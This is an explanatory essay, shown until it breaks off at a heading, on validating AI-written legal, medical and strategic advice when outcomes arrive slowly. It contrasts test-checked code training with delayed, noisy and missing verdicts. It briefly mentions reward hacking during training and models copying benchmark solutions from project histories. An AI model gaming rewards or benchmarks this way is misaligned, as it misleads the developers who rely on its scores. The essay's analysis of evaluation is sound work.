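# Validating AI outputs when feedback takes months: legal, medical and strategic reasoning

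## How checking code differs from checking legal, medical and strategic advice

Language models write code, and they also draft contract clauses, propose treatments and recommend business strategies. Validating these outputs means finding out whether people are justified in relying on them. Validating code can be quick because a computer can run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. Legal, medical and strategic advice can seldom be checked this way. Its quality may become clear only long after someone has acted on it, through a lawsuit, a stroke or the annual accounts, and in many cases it never becomes clear.

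A *verifier* is anything that judges an answer, such as a set of automatic tests, a senior lawyer reading a draft, or a court. *Ground truth* is the fact or result that settles whether the answer was right. It is *delayed* if it does not exist yet, or nobody can see it, when the answer has to be used. The *outcome* is what happens to the patient, client or organisation after someone acts on the advice. A *process measure* rates the work itself, such as the quality of a diagnosis or a memo, without waiting for the outcome.

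### From test result to training signal

SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks released in 2023, illustrates how code can be checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task comes from a resolved bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and it returns a change to the code. Two sets of tests then run on the changed code. The first set failed on the old code and should pass if the repair is right. The second set passed on the old code and must still pass, which guards against damage elsewhere. The model never sees the tests, and its answer is rejected if any test fails. In *SWE-rebench* (2025), a collection of 21,336 similar tasks, the median number of tests per task is 31 and the mean is 105.

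The time needed to check code varies by project, but training systems cap it at minutes. *VerlTool* (2025) allows 300 seconds to compute the result. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) checks code more strictly, using software that tries to prove mathematically that a program meets its written specification. It allows 30 seconds for one such tool, Dafny, and 90 for another, Nagini. A proof that does not finish in time counts as a failure.

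When code fails a test, the error message usually shows where the fault is, and the user can give it to the model and get a new version in the same sitting. The user can also request many versions and keep one that passes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that, with a perfect verifier, if each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that k attempts include a right one grows as 1 − e^(−pk). With p at 10 per cent, 30 attempts bring it to about 95 per cent. Thirty drafts of a contract clause may well include an excellent one too, but the client has no test to identify it.

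The same verdict can train the model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and used the method on mathematics problems and on instructions where a program can check whether the model complied. Its reward function v(x, y) equals a fixed number α (10 in the experiments) if answer y to prompt x is correct, and 0 otherwise. Training raises the average of v(x, y) minus a penalty, which is β times the distance between the trained model and the model it started from. The penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from that starting point.

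*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied the idea to code as well, using a compiler and a set of prepared test cases as the verifier. The model under training produced 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that question. Each step covered 32 questions, or 512 answers, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million graded answers in mathematics, code and logic. On a mathematics competition that was not part of the reward, accuracy rose from 15.6 to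 77.9 per cent.

DeepSeek had no such check for general helpfulness, so it trained a second model to score answers for helpfulness. It used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of a later training stage, because using them for longer risked *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

### Five conditions and three pieces of advice

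The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this experience into a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five conditions: there is an objective truth, in that everyone agrees which solutions are good; each solution can be checked in a few seconds; many checks can run at once; verdicts closely match the quality of solutions; and checks can rank solutions by degree as well as pass or fail them. Wei concedes that most benchmarks don't meet the last condition, but says that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems makes up for it. He doesn't measure ease or verifiability, so "proportional" is best read loosely.

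Three examples show how far professional advice falls from these conditions.

A software supplier asks a model for a clause that caps its liability to a customer at one year's fees. A court or an arbitrator will give a final ruling on the clause only if the parties have a dispute and do not settle. Most clauses never reach that stage. In England, the Limitation Act 1980 gives a party to an ordinary contract six years from the breach to sue. A breach in the third year of a contract can therefore lead to a claim nine years after signature, and the ruling would come later still.

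A doctor asks an AI for a care plan for a patient with high blood pressure, covering drug, dose, diet and follow-up. A cuff shows within weeks whether the pressure has fallen, but that reading is a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. The outcome that matters is whether the patient has a heart attack or stroke. SPRINT, a large American trial that reported in 2015, compared a strict and a looser blood-pressure target in 9,361 people and followed them for a median of 3.26 years. About 2.2 per cent of patients a year had a serious cardiovascular event under the looser target, compared with 1.65 per cent under the strict one. One patient's outcome is almost no evidence of a difference that small. A study needs thousands of patients to have adequate *statistical power*, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Malpractice claims take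 even longer, and they cover only patients who come to harm and sue. A 2006 review of American claims by Studdert, Mello and colleagues found an average of five years between the injury and the end of the claim.

If a company's board follows a memo's advice to enter a new national market, it can judge the advice by the company's own results. Ralph Biggadike found in a 1979 study that new businesses launched by large American corporations took eight years on average to become profitable. That figure is old, and a software firm might learn sooner. But board members may also disagree about what counts as success, since an entry that loses money can still keep a competitor out.

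| Wei's condition | Code with tests | Liability clause | Care plan | Market-entry memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Mostly, as far as the tests express the task | Partly; lawyers may differ until a court rules | Largely, though patients weigh side effects differently | Weak; profit, growth and risk compete |
| Fast | Seconds to minutes | Years, if ever | Weeks for the surrogate, years for the outcome | Years |
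| Scalable | Hundreds of checks at once | One dispute at a time | Thousands of patients, in a costly trial | One entry at a time |
| Low noise | Fairly, with sound tests | Poor; the facts of the dispute intrude | Poor for one patient, good for thousands | Poor |
| Continuous | Possible, as the share of tests passed | Limited; a cap holds or fails | Yes, as pressure or event rates | Yes, in money |

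The care plan and the memo meet the fifth condition at least as well as code does, because blood pressure and profit are numbers. They fall furthest behind code on speed and scale, the two conditions that made the millions of graded answers in DeepSeek's run possible. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes coding runs in which one training step may need 512 test environments running in parallel. Memos about opening a subsidiary in Poland can't be tested this way, because each test would require opening a real subsidiary.

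There is some evidence that AI has progressed faster on tasks whose outputs are easier to check. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a conference talk by a company that evaluates AI models, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in strategic decision-making, where verification is weak or delayed. Wei points out that most benchmarks proposed so far have been easy to check and that AI has solved them, but he also notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence. *Benchmarking Real Work* likewise notes that tasks that are hard to grade drop out of test collections even within software engineering. The slow progress on strategy memos is therefore partly an impression, since nobody has an easy way to measure it. Wei's law also leaves open whether skill that a model gained on code carries over to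 advice.

### Costly, delayed and missing verdicts

"Hard to verify" covers three different difficulties, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Sometimes an answer can be checked today, but checking it takes a lot of work. A legal brief may cite forty cases, and someone has to read each one to see whether it supports the point. Wei's example is an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write. Code has this difficulty too. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that running tests requires a working copy of each project's environment, and that many private and older codebases have no usable tests. Money, labour and better tools all help, as does preparing an answer key or a good set of tests, which makes every later check easy.

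Other verdicts are unavailable however much a company spends, because they depend on future events. When the board votes, the company's results for its third year in Poland do not exist yet. Until they do, the board can only use evidence from elsewhere. It might run a *backtest*, which tests the model on past cases whose results the tester knows and the model does not. It might also check the model's *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the ventures to which it gave a 70 per cent chance should have succeeded.

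Some advice is never tested. Courts don't rule on a clause that nobody disputes, and a board that rejects a memo recommending market entry won't learn what entry would have earned. Even when there is a result, it may be largely due to luck.

One piece of advice usually contains some claims that can be checked now, some that can be checked only later, and some that can never be checked by observation. If the advice is to prescribe a drug to prevent stroke, a pharmacist can check today whether it is safe alongside the patient's other medicines. It will take five years to see whether the patient has a stroke in that time. If the patient stays well, no one can observe whether they would have stayed well without the drug.

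*Limits of Reliability and Scaling* divides tasks more formally. A task is "fully verifiable" if the question alone determines the right answer, "ideally verifiable" if further information would determine it, and "unverifiable" if some uncertainty, such as subjective disagreement, would remain whatever information was added. The further information works like a certificate, in that a checker who has it can confirm an answer efficiently, however hard the answer was to find. A court ruling would be such a certificate for the liability clause, but it may never come, and if it does, it will be years too late for the supplier who must sign this week.

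*LLM verification* (2025) instead distinguishes properties whose ground truth is human judgement, which are easy to verify, from properties whose ground truth lies in the world, which are hard to verify. This distinction fits the memo well, because a reader can tell at once whether its argument is clear, but not whether Polish customers will buy. It fits the clause less well, because the ground truth there is a human judgement that particular judges will make later, about events that have not happened yet.

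### Tests as imperfect stand-ins

Checking code differs from checking legal, medical or strategic advice only in degree. A test suite checks a sample of a program's behaviour, so a program can pass it and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) took code changes that had passed SWE-bench's checks and ran all of the developers' available tests on them, comparing each change with the human repair. On average, 7.8 per cent were incorrect. In one case, the model's repair to an encoding function stopped the matching decoding function from working with it.

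Tests can also reject correct code. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of those 500, the ones its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in the tests or the problem description for at least 59.4 per cent of the 138. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functions that the description did not request.

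The 59.4 per cent applies to problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, which would be 16 per cent of the whole set if all the others were sound. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent for the whole set, which OpenAI's count suggests was too low. OpenAI also found *leakage*, meaning that information about the result had reached the models, here through their training data. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

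OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Its AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), and its human engineers counted 249 (34.1 per cent). The engineers were also more likely to fault tests for checking too little, which could let incomplete work pass. OpenAI has a stake in how its own models score, but an independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, also judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

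These audits show that even for code, a score can have poor *criterion validity*, meaning that it poorly predicts the result it is meant to stand for. But they also show that engineers can detect the problem. They could run a rejected solution, read the test it failed and decide within hours whether the solution or the test was at fault. The audits still took extensive human review, and OpenAI's first attempt at cleaning the set had missed many of the flaws. Auditing a verifier of liability clauses in the same way would require rulings on both the clauses it approved and those it rejected.

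*Dockerless* (Zeng and colleagues) describes an *AI judge*, a language model that grades another model's answer. This one assesses code changes by reading the project without running anything. On problems from SWE-bench Verified it scored 81, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 means that it always ranks a correct change above an incorrect one. A model trained with the judge's grades as its reward solved 62.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.4 per cent for a model trained with real tests. But the judge itself was trained on 3,700 issues that already had test results, using only the reasoning that had reached the same verdict as the tests. The method therefore relied on correct answers that were quick to obtain, which legal, medical and strategic advice do not supply.

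### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much optimism about supervising AI rests on the idea that good work is easier to recognise than to produce. This is clearly true of some problems in computer science, such as Sudoku, where a solution takes a moment to check but may take very long to find. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as checkers of one another's answers and found that this advantage depends on the task. Checking the answer to a factual recall question takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

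Jan Leike, who researches AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), defends the optimistic view for a limited field. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* discusses an obvious counter-example, which is that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. Leike thinks the important question is whether the rule holds for the things people care about, and he claims that it holds for academic research, including alignment research.

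*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on its author's differences with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, takes the other side, using the example of buying a fridge. The buyer cannot verify that a fridge is the best one by his own long-term values. A purported mathematical proof would not help, because he does not understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. One reply objects that the meaning of "problem" has shifted, since complexity theory deals with formally stated questions and choosing a fridge is not one.

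The optimists' better reply is that a client need not be able to check every possible answer, because the client can refuse whatever is too obscure and ask for a version that is easier to check. A supplier can insist on wording that courts have already upheld, and a board can ask for a memo whose assumptions it can look up one by one. Specific objections are also easier to assess than general assurances. If a reviewer says that the liability cap contradicts an indemnity elsewhere in the contract, a lawyer can confirm it in minutes, but to confirm that the contract has no gaps, the lawyer would have to think through every dispute that might arise.

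These moves reduce the work of checking but do much less to reduce the delay. A familiar clause lowers the uncertainty about how a court would rule, but the dispute that will test it has not happened, and the facts that will decide the ruling are not available to the model that drafted the clause or the lawyer who reads it.

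## Why the eventual outcome may not show whether advice was good

If a board keeps an AI's memo, enters the Polish market and grades the advice eight years later, the result will reflect luck and everything else that happened in the meantime as well as the quality of the advice. The company will never learn how the rejected option would have gone, and many results are too rare or too private to collect. By the time the result is known, the model that wrote the memo will probably be out of use.

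### How many results it takes to outweigh chance

Suppose 60 per cent of the ventures one AI model recommends succeed, compared with 50 per cent for another model. A company that tries five from each in a year can easily misjudge which model is better. The weaker model will have more successes in about 26 per cent of such years, and the two will tie in another 24 per cent.

A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed to tell two success rates apart:

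n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of decisions in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value z₁ limits false alarms. It is 1.96 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, so if the two rates were equal, one comparison in 20 would wrongly show a difference. The value z₂ sets the statistical power and is 0.84 for a power of 80 per cent. With these values, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. Each p(1 − p) is the variance of a single success-or-failure result, which measures how much results vary by chance.

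For rates of 60 and 50 per cent, the variances are 0.24 and 0.25, which sum to 0.49. The squared difference is 0.01, so n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 decisions in each group. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, halving that difference roughly quadruples n. The table applies the formula to a firm that makes five major decisions a year, split equally between two models.

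| Success rates compared | Decisions per group | Years needed at five decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 | 7 |
| 75% and 50% | 55 | 22 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 154 |
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 | about 625 |

If the firm already knew that half its ventures succeed without AI, it could follow the model's advice every time and compare its success rate with that figure. It would then need about 194 decisions to detect a rise to 60 per cent, which would still take 39 years. These figures also assume that the results are independent. Five ventures launched into the same recession may all fail together, in which case they provide less evidence than five independent results.

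Serious medical events are rarer than business failures, so studies of them need even larger samples. If better care plans cut the share of patients who have a stroke within a year from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, a study needs about 10,800 patients in each group to detect the improvement. A longer study needs fewer patients. Over four years the shares grow to roughly 8 and 6 per cent, and about 2,550 patients per group are enough. The firm can't make up for a small sample this way, because following one venture for longer still gives it only one case.

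Whether investment advice looks good can depend on when it is judged. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) propose a procedure for testing AI judges of investment reasoning. They note that a sound long-term case for buying a share may look wrong for two quarters and prove right over five years. A short-term trade can also make money by accident. They accept that returns are the final test over a long enough period, but developers have to choose between models well before then.

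### Good decisions and good results

Decision analysts separate the quality of a decision from the quality of its result. A decision is good if it was sensible given what the decision-maker could know at the time, including how likely each result was and how much it mattered. A patient who dies in surgery may therefore have been right to choose it, and driving home drunk is a bad decision even if the driver arrives safely.

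People readily accept this distinction but find it hard to apply. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

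The physician had the same information in both versions, so the ratings should have matched. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the success higher in 44.3 per cent of the comparisons and the failure higher in 9.3 per cent, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Each student saw both versions, spaced well apart, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably made the effect look smaller.

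Baron and Hershey called this *outcome bias*. They asked the last eight of their 20 students whether results ought to count. Seven said no but still showed the bias, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the results. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online and found the effect again.

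A hospital that reviews AI care plans after the fact risks the same bias. To reduce it, the hospital can hide the results from its reviewers and show them only the information the model had when it made the plan. If that record is missing, reviewers can reasonably treat a bad result as a first sign of poor judgement, because the danger may have been visible at the time. Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes.

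Judging the decision instead of its result is harder when the odds are unknown. The researchers told the students that the operation killed 8 per cent of patients, but nobody can tell a board the probability that a Polish subsidiary will fail. A reviewer of the memo therefore has to estimate the odds as well as judge how the memo used them. Chang and colleagues warn that expert reviewers of investment decisions may disagree, overvalue presentation and be unable to tell good judgement from luck.

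### The result of the option not taken

Even a perfectly recorded result shows only what followed from the option someone chose. Collecting more results does not show what would have followed from the other options, because the choices determine which results exist.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the labels, or known answers, that researchers use to test a predictive model. Its main example is bail, where an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, partly by predicting whether the defendant will return to court. If the judge releases the defendant, the court records show whether the prediction was right. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody finds out, so researchers can't tell whether an algorithm that would have released that person was right.

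Outcome data is missing for only some of the disagreements between the algorithm and people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When the AI system would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the company could use the repayment record to check which of them was right. When the system would have granted a loan that an officer had refused, the company could not check, because there was no loan to repay. A mistaken refusal mainly harmed the applicant, and that harm did not appear in the company's data.

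The same thing happens to professional advice whenever clients are free to ignore it. If a model makes 100 recommendations, clients follow 60 of them, and 54 of those 60 turn out well, the success rate looks like 90 per cent. But the rate over all 100 could be anywhere from 54 per cent, if all 40 ignored recommendations would have failed, to 94 per cent, if all 40 would have succeeded.

The width of this range equals the share of recommendations that clients ignored, so a larger sample alone would not narrow it. If clients followed 6,000 of 10,000 recommendations and 5,400 of those succeeded, chance would matter very little, but the range would still run from 54 to 94 per cent. The 90 per cent success rate among followed recommendations holds for all of them only if the ignored ones were as good, and clients usually have reasons for ignoring advice. A lawyer may have rejected the clauses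 that contained errors, which would make the true rate lower. A timid board may have rejected the boldest proposals, some of which would have succeeded.

The 54 successes also do not show whether the advice helped, because some or all of those clients might have done as well with another plan.

In a separate experiment about money, Baron and Hershey also told people what the rejected option would have produced. In one story, a man chose $200 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision at 15.1 on average when told the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when told it would have paid $300. The result of the rejected option swayed their ratings too, although it was also irrelevant to whether he had decided well.

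Two methods partly remedy this problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose one called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and two judges each see 100 defendants. One releases 90 and the other releases 80. The researchers take the 90, let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. Because everyone in both groups was released, the records show how they behaved. But the method gives no information about people whom even the lenient judge jailed. Statisticians can also estimate the value of untried choices from a system's logs, provided the system sometimes varied its choices. A board deciding on a single market entry has no such variation to draw on.

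*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes choosing at random which cases come with an AI recommendation, while a human still makes every decision. Suppose judges handle 1,000 cases with recommendations and 1,000 without, and jail 400 people in each group. Of those released, 90 miss court in the group with recommendations and 120 in the group without. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups began with about the same number of people who would miss court if released. The judges who saw recommendations must therefore have jailed about 30 more of these people, and about 30 fewer who would have come to court. This comparison works without knowing what any jailed person would have done if released.

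This design shows whether the recommendations helped the judges. It still gives only a range for how well the AI system would do alone, although D'Amour explains that combining the two groups gives a narrower range than using either separately. A medical trial in Kenya has used random assignment in this way, but a company can't both enter Poland and stay out to compare the results.

### Rare and private results

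Some advice is meant for rare events. If lawyers use an AI-drafted liability cap in 300 contracts, there is about a 5 per cent chance that they will see no disputes even if disputes arise in 1 per cent of such contracts. In general, when n cases pass without an event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Three hundred contracts without a dispute are also evidence only of how often disputes arise, not of whether a court would enforce the cap.

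The clauses tested in court are a poor sample of the clauses in use. When both sides can predict the ruling, they have good reason to settle and save the legal costs, so judges see a disproportionate number of close cases. Suppose 1,000 contracts produce ten disputes, eight of which settle, and the courts uphold the clause in one of the remaining two. That 50 per cent success rate is almost no evidence of how well the other 998 contracts were drafted. A very clear clause may help mainly by discouraging claims, and there is no record of the claims it prevents.

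Developers cannot see many of the outcomes. Settlement agreements often contain confidentiality terms, and arbitration usually takes place in private. A patient may have a stroke in another city, where a different hospital keeps the records. Companies announce their successful market entries and close the failed ones quietly, so a collection of public cases would make the advice look better than it was. Internal investigations have the opposite bias, because organisations seldom investigate decisions that turned out well.

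### Other causes at work in the meantime

The longer the wait for an outcome, the more other events can affect it. Between a strategy memo about a Polish subsidiary and the subsidiary's third set of accounts, the exchange rate may move, a competitor may leave the market, or the manager in charge may prove incompetent. A patient who starts a new drug may also give up smoking. A court's ruling on a contract clause may depend on which emails the other side finds.

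Some of this variation is as likely to help as to harm and averages out over many cases, but the rest does not, because it is linked to the decision to use the advice. For example, a clinic might use AI care plans for 1,000 patients and let doctors plan alone for another 1,000, with the doctors keeping the high-risk patients. Low-risk patients do well 95 per cent of the time and high-risk patients 70 per cent, whoever writes the plan.

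| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Patients who do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI care plans | 800 | 200 | 760 + 140 = 900 (90%) |
| Doctors alone | 200 | 800 | 190 + 560 = 750 (75%) |

The AI plans appear better by 15 percentage points, although the example assumes they made no difference. The sample is large enough to rule out chance, and a larger one would only make the clinic more confident in the wrong conclusion. If the clinic has recorded each patient's risk, it can compare patients with similar risk, and the gap disappears. It can't adjust for anything the doctors noticed but did not write down, such as how frail a patient looked. D'Amour describes the same problem in lending, where loan officers may act on impressions that are never recorded.

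Advice can also change how people behave. A supplier protected by a liability cap may accept riskier customers and so face more claims. A good plan may also fail because staff carried it out badly.

### Models that change before the results arrive

An AI model may not stay in use long enough to build up a record like a surgeon's ten-year results, which are evidence about a person who is still operating. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

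A firm that makes five major decisions a year averages less than one every seven weeks. At the recent pace, the lead would change hands about 37 times in the five years that an average American malpractice claim took.

These figures overstate the turnover that users experience. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, including those within the margin of error, and several leads would last moderately longer if only clear differences counted. Losing first place also doesn't remove a model from service. If the developer continues to offer it, a hospital can use the same tested version for years, though it gives up whatever improvements the newer models bring.

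If the hospital does switch, the old results become indirect evidence, because they apply to the new model only so far as the two behave alike on the cases that matter. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but still make some that the old one did not, and average benchmark scores will not show which. Changing the model's instructions or the documents it can search raises the same doubt, even when the model itself stays the same.

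### When outcomes do settle the matter in bulk

One reply is that a large number of results will not mislead, even if a single result may. Baron and Hershey accept a version of this, but stress that it works only within a series of similar decisions. The results of past decisions can improve the estimated odds for similar future ones, just as someone can learn how many cards in a deck are red by drawing from it.

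Small loans come close to meeting that requirement. A lender makes thousands of them on similar terms, learns within months who has repaid, and can measure the result in money. It can also estimate how refused applicants would have repaid by approving a small random share of them. If it keeps the same model throughout, the lender can tell from the repayment records whether the model selects borrowers better than the staff do. Some medical and legal work is similar, such as predicting which patients will miss an appointment next week or which routine invoices a customer will dispute.

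Pooling results across companies could extend this to rarer decisions. A developer whose model advises 1,000 companies, each making five major decisions a year, would have 5,000 results for every year of advice, far more than the 770 needed to tell 60 per cent from 50. But the companies would have to disclose their failures and agree on what counts as success. The developer would also need a fair comparison group, since companies that buy AI advice may be richer or better run than those that don't. And if the results take eight years to arrive, they will apply to a model the companies stopped using long before.

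Even when all of this works, the results establish only an average. They can show that following the model's advice succeeds more often than following the staff's, which is a good reason to use the model for the next thousand loans. But a borrower who was refused a loan on the model's advice can't tell from that average whether the refusal was a mistake.

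## Checking the parts of an answer that can be checked at once

A lawyer who has to approve one contract clause this week can't rely on an average success rate, but she can check many of the statements in the AI's answer before anyone signs. Claim-by-claim checking has four steps: splitting the answer into separate claims, sorting them by kind, checking each kind with a method that suits it, and reporting which claims remain unchecked.

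### One clause, five claims

Suppose the software supplier asks the model to draft its liability cap under English law. The customer is a small business that will pay £20,000 a month on the supplier's standard terms. The model's clause limits the supplier's total liability to the fees paid in the 12 months before a claim. In a note, the model writes that the cap is therefore £240,000 and that the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 permits such a cap if it is reasonable. The note also states that the Court of Appeal upheld a similar cap in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001) and concludes that a court would therefore enforce this one.

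The lawyer first splits the answer into statements that could each be true or false independently. Its last sentence contains two, because the model may describe *Watford* correctly and still be wrong about this clause.

| Claim | Kind | How to check it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer is a business and will sign the supplier's standard terms | Fact | Ask the supplier and read its emails with the customer | Correct |
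| The cap is £240,000 | Calculation | Apply the clause to the fee schedule | Wrong in the first year |
| The Act permits the cap if it is reasonable | Rule | Read section 3 in the current official text | Correct |
| The Court of Appeal upheld a similar cap in *Watford* | Source | Find the judgment, read it and look for later cases that changed it | Correct about the cap |
| A court would enforce this cap | Judgement | No immediate check | Unchecked |

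The calculation fails because the clause counts only fees already paid. If the software loses the customer's data at the end of the third month, the cap is £60,000, and a court may find a cap that low unreasonable. The lawyer can redraft the clause the same day. She can then tell the supplier that she has confirmed the facts, the rule and the case and corrected the figure, but has not confirmed that a court would enforce the cap. Under the Act, reasonableness depends on what the parties knew, or should have considered, when they signed. She can therefore collect much of the evidence now, but she can't know how a judge will weigh it.

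Part of a drug recommendation can also be checked at once. Suppose a model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day to prevent stroke in an 82-year-old woman who has an irregular heartbeat and weighs 58 kg. A pharmacist can check the dose against the American label, which halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a raised level of creatinine, a sign of weak kidneys. She meets the first two, so the recommended dose is twice what it should be. The label does not settle whether the drug's benefit outweighs her risk of bleeding, which is a matter of judgement.

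A market-entry memo might value the Polish market for payroll software at €120 million a year by multiplying 400,000 firms by €300. The multiplication is right, but if the business register shows that 250,000 of those firms have no employees, the market is only €45 million. No register shows how many of the other 150,000 would buy from a newcomer.

### Whether a cited case exists, supports the point and is still good law

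Legal citations need particular care because so many false ones have reached the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings, usually invented citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. The 2026 total of 1,390 is still higher than that of all earlier years combined, and the counts for recent quarters may rise as he finds more decisions.

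The database does not measure how often AI gets citations wrong, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without errors. It also misses many errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts overlook some false citations and don't mention others they notice, and that most state trial court decisions never reach the large databases. Lawyers are not responsible for most of the entries. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October and 885 involving people who represented themselves.

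An invented case is the easiest error to catch. A lawyer can look up the citation in CourtListener, a free database of American decisions. She has to match both the name and the number, since a real number may belong to another case. She also needs a source independent of the model. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known American example, the lawyers defended their invented cases by filing copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Searching for the name alone can mislead, because real decisions now quote fake cases to criticise them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the warnings that the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis attach to such decisions.

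Checking that a cited case exists misses many errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent misdescribed real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. The last two kinds are harder to spot, so they probably make up a larger share of all errors than of those that courts notice. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. A legal research tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case that does not support this, which a lawyer would discover only by reading the case.

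A real case that once supported the point may no longer be good law, because a higher court reversed it or a later decision overruled it. Lawyers check this with a *citator*, a service that tracks how later decisions treated each case. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that commercial citators require a paid subscription and that Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, is still building a free one. The case must also carry authority in the right place. A Texas ruling on liability caps, for example, does not bind an English judge, even if the model describes it accurately. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation is reliable only if it supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings.

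These checks have to cover the final version. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) reports that a Maryland law firm researched its cases in Westlaw, then edited the briefs with an AI system that introduced errors into the quotations. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented the decisions.

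### Software that checks citations

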